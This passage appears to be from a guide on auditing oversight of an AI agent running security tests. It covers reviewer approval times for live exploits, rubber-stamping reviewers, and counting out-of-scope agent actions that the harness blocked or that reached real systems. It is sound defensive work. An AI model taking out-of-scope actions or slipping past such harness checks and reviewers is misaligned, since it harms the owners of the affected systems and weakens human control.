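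Decision times help an auditor choose which approvals to examine. A series of five-second approvals for live exploits is suspicious, since people in the office-agent experiment typically spent more than half a minute on a detailed request. The owner should look at each reviewer's times separately, because an average can hide one person who approves everything immediately.

The owner should count out-of-scope actions that the harness blocked separately from those that reached a system. A rise in blocked actions may mean that the agent's instructions or the scope are unclear. A count of zero is reassuring only if the harness has recently blocked a deliberate out-of-scope test. If any out-of-scope action reached a system, the owner should stop the run and find out whose system it was.
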